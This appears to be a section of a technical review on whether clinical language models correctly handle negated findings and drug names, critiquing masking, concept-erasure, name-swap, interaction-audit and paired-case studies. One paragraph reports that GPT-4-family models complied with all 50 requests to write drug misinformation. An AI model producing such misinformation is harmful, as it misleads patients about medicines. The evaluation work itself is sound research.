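Fixing the threshold in advance is good practice, but a fall would be hard to interpret. "Hypermobility" is a finding as well as part of the diagnosis, and doctors also record its absence. Masking the word removes it from both "hypermobility of both knees" and "no hypermobility", so the model loses ordinary evidence for and against the syndrome as well as a name that gives away the diagnosis. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease* has the same problem, because its list of masked terms includes "wheeze". The study later dropped the whole chest examination field because it held phrases such as "wheeze present". That may be right for preventing leaks, but a model trained this way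 can't be used to find out how it handles "no wheeze".

Unchanged performance after masking is also ambiguous, because the remaining words can reveal the answer. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients. The models chose the right diagnostic group for 25.4% of patients when given a description reconstructed from records available at arrival, and for 45.3% when given the history from the discharge summary, whose author knew the diagnosis. Deleting diagnostic terms from every version lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points, but the gap between these two versions remained about 20 points.

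In a separate analysis of summaries, a simple word-based classifier relied on symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations that a list of disease names misses, such as "melena", black stools caused by bleeding in the gut. Zhu and colleagues point out that some of these details could have come from the patient at the bedside. They treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since their data contain no history written at arrival. In a test of negation, the experimenter should therefore check that masking "nitroglycerin" has lowered the estimate from near its maximum. If it is still 0.93, something else in the note is keeping it high.

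The placeholder can also become a clue, because it appears only where a diagnostic term stood. A note with six placeholders probably named its diagnosis six times. Zhu and colleagues report that their text classifiers picked up such clues. The paediatric study added its placeholder to the list of words its text model ignores, which is possible with a model that counts words but not with a finished language model. *Detection and Analysis of Drug Misuses*, which classifies social media messages, compares the original drug names with a placeholder, with deletion and with codes from a standard drug classification. But a code that identifies the drug keeps much of the information that masking is meant to remove. For the man's note, the simplest replacement is a drug unrelated to the heart, such as the hay fever tablet loratadine.

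### ShifaMind's masking test

*ShifaMind* uses both NegEx and masking, but its masking result is not a test of negation. The system uses 160 concepts, including symptoms, drugs and procedures, to assign diagnosis codes. In a sample of 5,000 notes, a plain keyword search marked a concept as present 137,602 times. NegEx reduced this to 122,762 by removing concepts that appeared only in denials, about three per note. The resulting labels train a part of the model that displays concepts to clinicians, and the diagnoses don't depend on that part's output. The 10.8% reduction therefore measures a change in the labels and doesn't show how the model treats "no" when it predicts a diagnosis.

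In the masking test, the developers took the five concepts most strongly correlated with each diagnosis in the training notes and masked every mention of them. For high cholesterol, these were "aspirin", "hypertension", "coronary", "cabg" (a heart bypass operation) and "diabetes". Across 917 pairs of a note and a correctly predicted diagnosis, the predicted probability of that diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, while that of the other diagnoses in the same notes fell by 0.020. The other diagnoses are a sensible control because they were predicted from the same masked notes. The gap is good evidence that the predictions depend on these words in particular.

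The effect of masking drug names and diagnostic terms doesn't show whether a model handles negation, because the procedure masks a concept name wherever it occurs, whether the note affirms or negates it. For example, two models might estimate the probability of high cholesterol from a note that reads "Hypertension. No diabetes." In one model, the first sentence might raise the probability by 0.16 and the second lower it by 0.03. The other model might ignore "No" and add 0.08 for hypertension and 0.05 for diabetes. If the effects simply add, masking both names lowers the probability by 0.13 in either model.

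The choice of cases also hides negation errors. All 917 pairs involve a diagnosis that the patient had and the model predicted. A model that treated "no diabetes" as diabetes would tend to predict diseases that patients don't have, and the test leaves out every such prediction.

Masking affirmed and denied mentions separately would test whether the model distinguishes between them. When "diabetes" supports a diagnosis, masking an affirmed mention should lower the diagnosis's predicted probability, while masking a denied one should leave it unchanged or raise it. This would take little extra work because the NegEx labels already exist, but NegEx's errors would carry over into the results.

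### Erasing chest pain from the model's vectors

Jordan and Shetty (2025), in *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making*, tried to remove the concept of chest pain from a model's internal vectors while leaving the text unchanged. Using a method called CausaLM, they attached a small classifier to a BERT encoder to predict whether a text contains the concept. Ordinary training would adjust the encoder to improve the classifier's predictions. They reversed the sign of that adjustment to make the concept undetectable from the vectors, and continued BERT's usual language training to keep the vectors useful. They then froze the encoder, trained a layer on top of it to predict 49 diseases, and compared its predictions with those of an ordinary BERT on 15,000 cases.

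All of this depends on the concept having been removed, and the evidence for that is weak. The aim was to raise the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, but the loss fell from 0.627 to 0.53. That is an improvement, equivalent to the classifier's typical probability for the right answer rising from about 53% to 59%. Jordan and Shetty nevertheless take the figures to mean that the classifier got no better at recognising chest pain.

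The fall in loss also doesn't prove that the vectors still contained information about chest pain. If 22% of the texts carried the label, a classifier that ignored the text and always predicted a probability of 22% would also have a loss of about 0.53. Jordan and Shetty don't report the percentage of texts with the label, so the loss is compatible with both thorough erasure and hardly any. A fairer check would train a new classifier on the frozen vectors and compare its loss with that of a classifier that always predicts this percentage.

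Jordan and Shetty's chest pain label is doubtful because they marked chest pain as present wherever they found keywords such as "chest". Such a rule gives "no chest pain" and "chest X-ray" the same label as "chest pain". CausaLM also allows a second classifier that keeps a related concept, such as breathlessness, from being erased along with chest pain, but Jordan and Shetty left it out for simplicity.

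They report the largest effects for bronchitis (0.2708) and anaemia (0.2076), with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis also near the top, and the smallest for bronchiolitis (0.0001). All the published values are positive. But the probabilities of the 49 diseases add up to 1 in each model, so the differences between the models must add up to zero, and some should be negative. The published values must therefore give only the size of each difference, so they can't show whether erasing chest pain made bronchitis more or less likely. Some of each difference may also come from the two models' different training, and a second ordinary BERT trained with a new random seed would have helped to measure this.

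Even if the erasure had been perfect, the result wouldn't show how the model handles negation, because erasing a concept removes the information about whether the patient has chest pain, whereas negating it adds the information that he doesn't. Model A scored 0.5 for "chest pain", −2.6 for "no chest pain" and −2.0 for the note with neither word. Erasure should move the first two scores to the same value, probably somewhere near −2.0. A model unaffected by the word "no" could show just as large an effect of erasure on a patient with chest pain. To erase polarity instead, one would train only on notes that mention chest pain and have the attached classifier distinguish affirmed from denied mentions.

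### Denied side effects in tweets

Reports about medicines often put a drug name and a denied finding in the same sentence. Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues (2021), in *NADE*, tested three encoders that pick out side effects mentioned in tweets. They used 73 real tweets that denied a side effect, such as one whose author had no pain or inflammation after an injection of the arthritis drug Humira. Averaged over five training runs, BERT wrongly marked 73.4 side effects in those 73 tweets, PubMedBERT 67.4 and SpanBERT 100.8.

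Scaboro and colleagues then tried two repairs. Passing the output through NegEx cut BERT's false alarms on these tweets to 24.4, but the share of real side effects it found fell from 65.6% to 58.0%. The filter had removed complaints like "I cannot sleep anymore", where the negation is part of the side effect. Adding 253 hand-written denials to the training data cut the false alarms to 23.2, and BERT still found 63.9% of the real side effects. Adding 100 tweets without any side effect made no difference, so the improvement came from the denials, not from having more data. SpanBERT gained less from the extra training and still had 65.2 false alarms.

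These are small models from 2021, and marking a phrase in a tweet is a different task from estimating a diagnosis. The study also does not show whether the drug names contributed to the errors. A model may have learned that a symptom next to "fluoxetine", an antidepressant, is usually a complaint about the drug. Replacing the drug name with a neutral word in both the denials and the complaints would test this. If false alarms on the denials fell sharply while the model still found the complaints, the drug name had been causing the model to ignore the "no".

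### Swapping one drug name for another

Replacing the generic name "nitroglycerin" with the brand name "Nitrostat" doesn't change the drug, so it shouldn't change a model's estimate. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, made such swaps in two sets of medical exam questions, and two physicians removed questions that the swap had made wrong or ambiguous. Accuracy fell by 4% on average, and for Llama-3-70B it fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. The larger models could match brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time when asked directly, so they didn't always use this knowledge when answering the exam questions.

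Gallifant and colleagues suspect memorisation because 99% of the test questions in one set and 34% in the other also appear in a large public collection of training text. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because accuracy fell more on the set with less overlap, and memorising a question could make a model either more or less sensitive to a changed name. Brand names are also rarer than generic names in training text, and this might explain part of the fall even if no questions were memorised.

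Later work also finds that models don't always use the drug knowledge they have. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could match brand-name drugs to their generic equivalents almost perfectly, yet each complied with all 50 requests to write misinformation that treated the two as different medicines. When told they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32, so some of the failure came from compliance rather than confusion about the drugs.

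One remedy is to have the model look the drug up. *TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that consults drug labels and other databases before it answers. By its developers' own figures, its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 between brand names, generic names and descriptions of the drug, compared with 9.96 for GPT-4o. These figures compare averages, and a system could keep the same accuracy while getting different questions wrong under each name, so a test on clinical notes should compare the answers one by one. *ColdDDI* (2026), a benchmark for predicting drug interactions, sets up the comparison this way, replacing both names in a pair with up to three synonyms and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

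Replacing a drug name with an invented one instead of a blank can still give the model information about the drug, because parts of drug names have meaning. The ending "-cillin", for example, marks a penicillin. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two halves of 653 drug names with the same kind of two-by-two comparison as the one for "no" and "chest pain". They scored the real name, the real ending on an invented beginning, the real beginning on an invented ending, and a wholly invented name. When Qwen2.5-7B chose a definition for each drug, the name's effect came mainly from the ending for 206 names and mainly from the combination of both halves for 157. For 250 names, the model didn't reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one.

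Mo and colleagues calculated these effects from probabilities, so the curve that produced a false interaction in Model B may have affected some of the classifications. Whatever the exact counts, replacing "clopidogrel" with a made-up "dimigrel" may leave the model with a strong hint that the patient is taking an anti-clotting drug, and an experimenter who believed the replacement had removed that information would misread the result.

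None of these name-swapping studies also changed whether a finding was affirmed or denied. Testing both changes together requires six versions of the man's note, with "Chest pain." and "No chest pain." each followed by nitroglycerin, Nitrostat or loratadine. Deleting "No" should shift Model A's log-odds by about 3.1 with all three names. It should shift Model C's by 3.1 with loratadine but only 0.2 with nitroglycerin. If the shift with Nitrostat is also 0.2, "No" has little effect on Model C's output when the drug appears under either name. If it is 3.1, the weakened effect is specific to the word "nitroglycerin".

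## An audit of how five medical models use absent findings

Model C ignored "No" only when the note also named nitroglycerin, so an experimenter would have to think of editing both to find the fault. Liao, Deng and Ren's audit of July 2026 searches for such combinations automatically. It divides each patient's case into pieces of evidence, runs a model on every combination of them, and identifies those with a large joint effect. It also labels absent findings separately from present ones, which ShifaMind's masking test did not do.

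### 256 versions of each patient

The audit covers five small open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Four are medical (OpenBioLLM, MedGemma, BioMistral and Med42), and Qwen2.5 is a general model. Most of the cases are 500 synthetic patients from the DDXPlus dataset. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) generated the dataset's roughly 1.3 million patients, covering 49 conditions, using a knowledge base compiled from over 20,000 medical papers. Two collections of written case descriptions, CupCase and MedCase, supply another 200 cases each.

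For each DDXPlus patient, the audit selects eight findings, including some that fit the correct diagnosis, some that fit a rival and some that are absent. It shows or hides each finding as a whole, so "no recent travel" is a single unit. Eight units give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and the model receives one prompt for each. The written cases have six units and 64 combinations. Each prompt asks for the letter of one candidate diagnosis, and the letters' log-probabilities give the margin.

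The two-by-two comparison measures the interaction of two units. For any set *S* of units, the general formula is

*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*), added up over every subset *T* of *S*,

where *v*(*T*) is the margin when the prompt shows only the units in *T*, and |*S*| is the number of units in *S*. A subset counts positively if it leaves out an even number of the units in *S*, and negatively if it leaves out an odd number. For three units A, B and C,

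*I* = *v*(ABC) − *v*(AB) − *v*(AC) − *v*(BC) + *v*(A) + *v*(B) + *v*(C) − *v*(none).

The result is the part of the joint effect that the single units and pairs don't account for. The audit measures interactions among at most three units and keeps those with a magnitude of at least 0.5.

Triples make up 59.5% of the interactions it keeps on DDXPlus, close to their 61% share of all sets of up to three that eight units can form (8 singles, 28 pairs and 56 triples). The figure is therefore not evidence that the models are especially prone to combining three findings. Triples are also noisier than pairs, because they combine eight scores instead of four. Rewording that typically shifts a two-by-two interaction by 0.6 would shift a triple by about 0.85, which is enough to cross the threshold by chance.

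### Evidence for one diagnosis and against another

A large interaction is a fault only if it makes no medical sense. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), a similar study of legal cases, had 16 legal experts and volunteers label each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. One label per phrase isn't enough in medicine because the same finding can support one candidate diagnosis and be irrelevant to another. For example, a rash is good evidence for lupus, an autoimmune disease, but not for an inguinal hernia, a bulge in the groin.

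Liao and colleagues therefore give each finding a role relative to the diagnosis being considered. The table illustrates these roles with invented findings for acute coronary syndrome.

| Role | Example | Expected effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the diagnosis | Sweating | Usually raises it |
| Supports a competitor | Diarrhoea | May lower it |
| Excludes or weakens the diagnosis | No chest pain | Lowers it, often only slightly |
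| Background or risk | Smokes | Depends on the case |
| Probably irrelevant | Itchy scalp | Little or none |

If the diagnosis in question were gastroenteritis, "No chest pain" could reasonably raise the margin, because it weakens a rival.

The software then labels each interaction provisionally. It flags possible misuse of absent evidence when an interaction is positive and includes an absent finding. This rule can flag sensible behaviour. Suppose two denials each lower the margin of acute coronary syndrome by 1.0, but together lower it by only 1.5 because they overlap. Their interaction is −1.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 = +0.5, just enough for a flag, although both denials moved the margin in the right direction.

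The rule can also miss a real error because it checks only for positive interactions. Chest-wall tenderness makes a heart cause less likely, so a model that ignored the "No" in "No chest-wall tenderness" would wrongly lower the margin, and the rule would not flag it.

### Eleven invalid interactions

On DDXPlus, suspected misuse of absent findings made up 2.2% of total interaction strength, the sum of the sizes of all interactions regardless of sign. The share ranged from 1.2% for OpenBioLLM to 3.0% for BioMistral. Plausible support for the diagnosis made up 41.9%, and evidence that conflicted or cancelled out made up 47.1%. The 2.2% also depends on how many absent findings the cases contain and how strongly the models react to everything else, so it is not an error rate for denials. The figure excludes the 400 written cases because the audit gave their findings only broad labels.

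Five medical reviewers then judged 130 strong interactions without knowing which model each came from or its provisional label. They judged 11 invalid, all from the group of 20 with suspected misuse of absent findings. All five reviewers gave the same verdict on 77% of the items. Because the suspected group had only 20 items, the 95% confidence interval for its invalid share runs from about 34% to 74%.

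The concentration of invalid interactions in one group is also weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers' instructions gave an absent finding that raises support in the wrong direction as an example of an invalid interaction. The sample had no separate group for suspected misuse of irrelevant findings. Liao and colleagues also had reviewers judge 100 random strong interactions that the software had not flagged as suspicious, and about 10 were invalid. At that rate, the chance of finding none among the other 110 items in the first review would be about 1 in 100,000. The two samples had different mixtures of interactions, but the second shows that invalid interactions also occur outside the suspected group.

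In several of the invalid cases, "no recent travel" appeared in interactions that raised support for an asthma attack, allergic sinusitis or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The reviewers saw no reason why a lack of travel should point to any of these. This is a different mistake from reading "no chest pain" as "chest pain", because a model that missed the "no" would treat the patient as a traveller, and travel doesn't point to asthma either. The model may have picked up an accidental association with the phrase, or it may have used the phrase to lower support for a rival diagnosis. That would be reasonable if the closest rival were a disease caught abroad, such as Ebola, which is in DDXPlus. The reviewers could see the list of candidate diagnoses and take this into account.

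Other invalid cases involved inguinal hernia and a field recording whether skin lesions peel off. Saying that the lesions don't peel implies that the patient has lesions, so a model that responds as though there were a skin problem may have processed the statement correctly. Its error would then be to link the skin problem to the hernia.

DDXPlus is a poor source of the denials that matter most to a doctor. Its records list the findings a patient has, and Fansi Tchango and colleagues don't guarantee that their reference diagnoses account for all the relevant negative findings. A doctor who commented on one of their patients, a 79-year-old woman with chest pain, pointed out that recording only positive findings would leave out key questions about her heart. The models' failures in the audit are therefore weak evidence of how they would handle "no chest pain" in a patient with suspected heart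 trouble.

Removing one unit at a time recovered none of the 11 invalid interactions, and a search that stopped at pairs recovered 4. The search up to triples was guaranteed to recover all 11 because the reviewers had chosen them from its output. The 11 can therefore be used to compare the simpler searches, but not to estimate how many failures the triple search misses. For a fair comparison, reviewers would need to judge a separate sample from each search.

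### Deletion compared with "not specified"

The main experiment hides a finding by deleting it, but Liao and colleagues also tried neutralisation on 200 of the DDXPlus cases. The table shows how many suspicious interactions each method produced per case, and their share of total strength. Positive interactions count as suspicious here if they include an absent finding, or if they consist only of uninformative findings or only of findings that support a rival.

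| Model | Per case, deletion | Per case, neutralisation | Share, deletion | Share, neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2.38 | 2.17 | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| MedGemma | 1.60 | 0.86 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| BioMistral | 1.38 | 0.15 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Med42 | 1.38 | 0.87 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.61 | 0.14 | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Qwen2.5 behaves much the same under deletion and neutralisation, so deletion can't explain most of its suspicious interactions. BioMistral has 89% fewer suspicious interactions under neutralisation, but their share of total interaction strength only halves. If the average suspicious interaction stayed about as strong, BioMistral's total interaction strength must have dropped by almost 80%. Neutralisation would then have weakened its ordinary interactions too, so the 89% fall doesn't show that nearly all the suspicious ones were artefacts of deleting text.

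One possible cause is that the words "not specified" have little effect on BioMistral. It would then treat "Fever: not specified" almost like "Fever", so hiding a finding would barely change its output and every interaction would shrink. A model that responds little to "no" might well respond little to "not specified" for the same reason, and neutralisation would make it look safer than it is. Comparing "Fever: not specified" with both "Fever" and a prompt that doesn't mention fever would test this explanation. The two methods also used different instructions, which may also have changed the results. The neutralised prompt included an instruction not to assume that an unspecified finding was present or absent.

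Liao and colleagues used neutralisation as the last of three filters on a separate list of 300 suspected failures. They kept only interactions that persisted when they changed the prompt's wording, then the order of the options, and then the way of hiding a finding. This cut the list to 120 and raised the share that reviewers judged invalid from 55% to 80%.

The number of invalid interactions, however, fell from 165 to 96, so the filters removed 69 that the reviewers had confirmed as invalid. The neutralisation step alone removed 60 interactions, of which 39 were invalid. Those 39 may have been artefacts of deletion, in which case removing them was right. The reviewers' verdicts can't settle this, because the reviewers judged only whether an interaction made medical sense, and neither an artefact nor a real misuse does. The filters are useful for collecting solid examples, but using them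 to estimate how common failures are would give too low a figure.

### Editing the suspicious findings directly

In a follow-up, Liao and colleagues made three different edits to each of 86 DDXPlus records and looked at cases where the model had chosen the right diagnosis before the edit. They counted a change as strong if the right diagnosis's score moved by at least 0.5, its margin moved by at least 1.0, or its rank changed.

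For "no recent travel", the edits removed the statement, marked travel as unspecified, or said that the patient had travelled. Strong changes followed 11.6% of the edits (17 of 147 comparisons, from 11 patients) to records where the audit had found a large travel effect, and 5.6% (15 of 270, from 20 patients) where it had found a small one. The rank of the correct diagnosis changed only once in the first group. Liao and colleagues therefore treat the travel effect as a secondary example. Only the third type of edit changes the finding from absent to present, but the published figures combine it with the other two, which leave travel unknown.

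The skin findings had a larger effect. In the hernia records, 29.3% of the edits caused a strong change. The score of the correct diagnosis fell after 5.2% of them, while the score of its strongest competitor fell after 44.3%. The skin findings had mostly supported skin diseases and allergies over the hernia, so removing them tended to help the correct diagnosis.

This can be consistent with the main experiment, even though the skin findings appeared in positive interactions for hernia there. For example, if a skin finding alone lowers the hernia margin by 1.0 and has an interaction of +0.6 with pain on effort, it lowers the margin by 0.4 when both are in the record. Deleting it then raises the margin by 0.4. The positive interaction is medically odd, but it doesn't mean the model relies on a rash to diagnose a hernia. Sensitivity to skin findings isn't a fault in itself. Where a rash was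 relevant to the diagnosis, 45.0% of the edits caused a strong change.

The myasthenia gravis case resembles the nitroglycerin problem. The record included a sentence about relatives who had the disease, which is relevant, but the sentence also contained the exact name of an answer option. Removing the sentence lowered the margin substantially and in one example changed the model's first choice. Describing the relatives' muscle weakness without naming the disease would separate the medical evidence from the name. Substituting "No family history of myasthenia gravis" would test negation, because that sentence would also raise the margin of a model that only matches names.

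### Whole findings and the word "no"

The main experiment never replaces "no recent travel" with "recent travel", so the interactions it measures are between findings. It can't show whether a model connects "no" to "travel" or would have reacted the same way without the "no". Replacing each absent finding in the full record with its affirmed version would help, and would take only one more prompt per absent finding. This test would still need an unrelated denial as a control, because a model like Model B lowers its estimate for every "no".

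The models also had to answer with a letter, without writing out any reasoning first. Larger models that reason first may do better, but being larger doesn't guarantee it. *Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors* tested five frontier models while controlling both present and absent findings, and their accuracy ranged from 31.6% to 100%.

No other group appears to have repeated the audit yet. The closest later evidence is in *NSIDDx*, which reports 26 cases of negation inversion. Some, such as the denied hemoptysis, truly reverse the polarity of a finding, unlike the travel examples. But the system makes these errors while translating symptoms into a standard medical vocabulary, before it scores any diagnosis, so they neither confirm nor contradict what Liao and colleagues found.

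## What labelled and paired clinical tests show

Deleting and masking words can produce text that no doctor would write, so it helps to compare the results with tests that use only complete text. Two kinds exist for clinical language. In assertion detection, someone marks a finding in a real note, and the model labels it as present, absent or another assertion status. In paired tests, two complete case descriptions differ in a few details that change the correct diagnosis.

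### Labelling findings as present or absent

Kocaman and colleagues report overall accuracies that combine all assertion statuses, so their scores for individual labels on the i2b2 test data are more informative about negation.

| Model | Present | Absent | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.759 |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o | 0.937 | 0.891 | 0.692 |
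| NegEx | – | 0.897 | – |

The results table doesn't name the metric for single labels, but the paper elsewhere refers to F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's "absent" labels that are right) with recall (the share of absent findings that it labels as absent):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-4o scored about the same on absent findings as NegEx, a set of rules from 2001, but the comparison may understate GPT-4o's performance. The terms of the i2b2 dataset prohibit sending it to a cloud service, so Kocaman and colleagues altered the personal details and medical terms before running GPT-4o. An odd replacement could make a sentence harder to interpret, even though replacing one symptom with another shouldn't change whether the symptom is negated.

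The fine-tuned Llama model also had an easier task than a diagnostic model. It received the marked finding with only two sentences on either side, because its labels were worse with the whole document. A model that estimates the risk of acute coronary syndrome has to find the relevant denials in the full note by itself.

In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on English-language radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. Each model had to remove the passages in which the radiologist denied a finding. The researchers then checked which of twelve alert words, such as "fracture" and "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), the model had removed. It should remove a word if the radiologist denied the finding and keep it if the radiologist affirmed or suspected the finding.

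The 1,200 test reports contain 2,385 alert words, about half of them (1,160) in denials. A program that removed every alert word would therefore have an F1 of about 0.65. The table shows the real models' results, with separate recall figures for denials in ordinary wording and denials in symbols or shorthand.

| Model | F1 | Recall, ordinary wording | Recall, symbols or shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
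| Bio_ClinicalBERT, trained on expert labels | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.937 |
| BERT, trained on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.949 | 0.990 | 0.661 |

The encoder in the first row was trained on 4,200 reports labelled by experts. The three generative models were given only instructions and ten examples in their prompt, yet GPT-5.3 Chat scored within about one point of the encoder. The examples may have helped considerably. Without them, Gemma 4 scored 0.878 and Qwen3.6-Plus 0.836. However, those scores come from a different set of about 80 reports, which the researchers had also used to develop the prompt.

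The hardest denials to detect were written in shorthand, such as "(–) Metastasis" and "Dense MCA sign: No" (the MCA is an artery in the brain). Gemma 4 missed about 31 of the 169 shorthand denials. BERT missed about 57 when trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels, although GPT-5.3 Chat itself missed about five.

GPT-5.3 Chat missed about 17 denials but wrongly removed about 44 alert words. These counts are inferred from its overall recall of about 0.985 and its F1 of 0.974, which together imply a precision of about 0.963. In a hospital alert system, staff would not be warned about those 44 affirmed or suspected findings.

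The test has few or no examples of some important cues. None of its alert words was negated by a prefix, as in "nontumoral", and only nine were in the speculative statements that the researchers grouped with denials. Radiology reports also offer little chance to test "denies". All the reports came from one hospital group, whose radiologists may word their findings in similar ways.

Weng and colleagues give the same label to a finding that the radiologist ruled out and one that nobody could assess, for instance because the patient moved during the scan. This suits an alert system, which should not send an alert in either case. But the difference between absent and unknown matters for diagnosis, and a model could score perfectly on this test without telling them apart.

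### Why a correct label doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis

Developers usually use separate encoders to label findings and to predict diagnoses. They might, for example, fine-tune one copy of BioBERT for labelling and another for diagnosis. The diagnosis copy has different weights and no training on the "absent" label, so the labelling copy's score of 0.972 doesn't apply to it.

A generative model can do both tasks with the same weights, but the prompts differ. A labelling prompt names chest pain as the finding to classify, while a diagnostic prompt may not mention it outside the note. Similarly, Gallifant and colleagues found that large models could match drug names when asked directly but didn't always do so while answering exam questions.

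One could measure this gap for negation by having the same model label chest pain and estimate the risk of acute coronary syndrome from the same notes. Suppose an experimenter has 200 pairs of notes that differ only in whether they end with "Chest pain." or "No chest pain." The model labels both notes correctly in 190 pairs, but gives the note with the denial a lower risk in only 150 of those. An assertion test would show that the model labels 95% of the pairs correctly, but it wouldn't detect the 40 pairs in which the model labels the denial correctly and doesn't lower its risk estimate.

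A low assertion score is more informative than a high one. If a model can't label metastasis as absent in "(–) Metastasis" when asked directly, there is little reason to trust it to use that denial correctly in a diagnosis.

### MedEinst and cases with a changed diagnosis

Paired cases test the diagnosis itself. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases from DDXPlus, the synthetic patient dataset that Liao and colleagues used in their audit. The MedEinst team selected patients whose correct diagnosis and closest rival had nearly equal probabilities in the dataset. A language model then replaced the findings that favoured the correct diagnosis with findings typical of the rival and left the rest of the case unchanged.

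In the worked example, a 22-year-old man has sudden, stabbing chest pain and is short of breath. In the original case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the edited case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, so the correct diagnosis is a clot in the lung. Both versions mention relatives with a collapsed lung, which makes the original diagnosis tempting even in the edited case.

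This edit replaces one affirmed finding with another, so it doesn't test negation. The case does say that the man hasn't travelled abroad in the past four weeks, but this denial is the same in both versions. Chen and colleagues break the pairs down by disease and specialty but don't report how many edits change a finding from present to absent or back, so it is unclear how many of the 5,383 pairs test negation, if any.

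The study's main measure, the bias trap rate, is the percentage of correctly diagnosed original cases for which the model repeats the original diagnosis after the edit. The table divides the rest of these cases into those where the model switched to the correct new diagnosis and those where it gave some other answer. This split is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Original case correct | Of these: switched correctly | Kept the original diagnosis | Gave another answer |
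|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Some of these failures may come from cases that remain ambiguous after the edit. For example, a young man with stabbing chest pain and a family history of collapsed lungs could have a collapsed lung even if he once had a clot. However, four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

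GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had also checked the pairs, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of them agreed that the edited case pointed to the new diagnosis. When the same models had to diagnose the edited cases themselves, they kept the old diagnosis in 46% to 61% of the cases whose original version they had diagnosed correctly. Confirming a suggested diagnosis is easier than producing one, just as labelling a marked finding is easier than using it.

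Chen and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, the reasoning never mentioned the changed evidence. If a model can overlook a previous blood clot, it could presumably overlook a denial too. It would then have failed to use the sentence at all, so the error wouldn't show that it had misread "no".

### MamaBench and the problem of harder cases

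For *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) had a three-person medical team write 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, birth and childhood illness. The cases are in the words of patients or parents, and the second case in each pair changes as few details as possible. The team used five kinds of edit: replacing a symptom, making the illness more severe, changing a risk factor, changing the timing and adding another condition.

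Negation is not one of the five. Replacing a symptom or changing a risk factor could involve a denial, but Adewuyi and colleagues don't report how often it does. MamaBench, like MedEinst, therefore tests whether a model detects decisive details, and its scores don't show how well the model handles negation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed 82.0% of the first cases, and both cases in 60.8% of the pairs. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 77.4% and 57.6%. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged whether the answers were correct, so its mistakes could have affected these percentages.

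MamaBench also reports a bias trap rate, 25.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25.6% for GPT-5.4, but it counts any wrong answer on the second case, whereas MedEinst counts only a repeat of the first diagnosis. By MamaBench's definition, GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 71% instead of 52%.

Counting every wrong answer on the second case makes it hard to distinguish attachment to the original diagnosis from ordinary difficulty. In the published counts, GPT-4o with the researchers' system for retrieving medical reference text was right on the first case in 167 pairs and wrong on the second in 60 of those, a trap rate of 35.9%. Across all 217 pairs, it was wrong on the second case 78 times, which is also 35.9%.

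GPT-4o was no more likely to fail the second case when it had got the first one right. If the model strongly tended to stick with the original diagnosis, one would expect more failures in those pairs. Familiarity with a topic could hide such an effect by making both cases easier, but the simplest explanation for the model failing 36% of the second cases, compared with 23% of the first, is that the second cases were harder.

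Testing negation this way would require a second case that denies a finding the first affirms. But many denials lower the probability of a diagnosis without changing which diagnosis ranks first. Suppose a model gives the 58-year-old man a 0.20 risk of acute coronary syndrome with "No chest pain." and 0.45 with "Chest pain.", while another diagnosis stays at 0.50. The denial lowers the estimated risk, but the top diagnosis is the same for both notes. A benchmark that scores only the top diagnosis would miss this effect, so the experimenter also needs the probabilities.

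The automatic edits in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021) included added negations. An unchanged output is a sign of robustness if the edit is a misspelling, but an error if the edit adds a "no" that reverses an important finding. The results for added negations are therefore evidence of robustness only where the edit left the correct label unchanged.

### Choosing "No consolidation" when consolidation is present

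*CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested negation words more directly, but on models that take images as well as text. The model sees a chest X-ray and must choose which finding is present. For an X-ray with consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the options might be "Consolidation", "No consolidation" and "Atelectasis" (partial collapse of the lung). The table shows the models' choices on 235 such questions.

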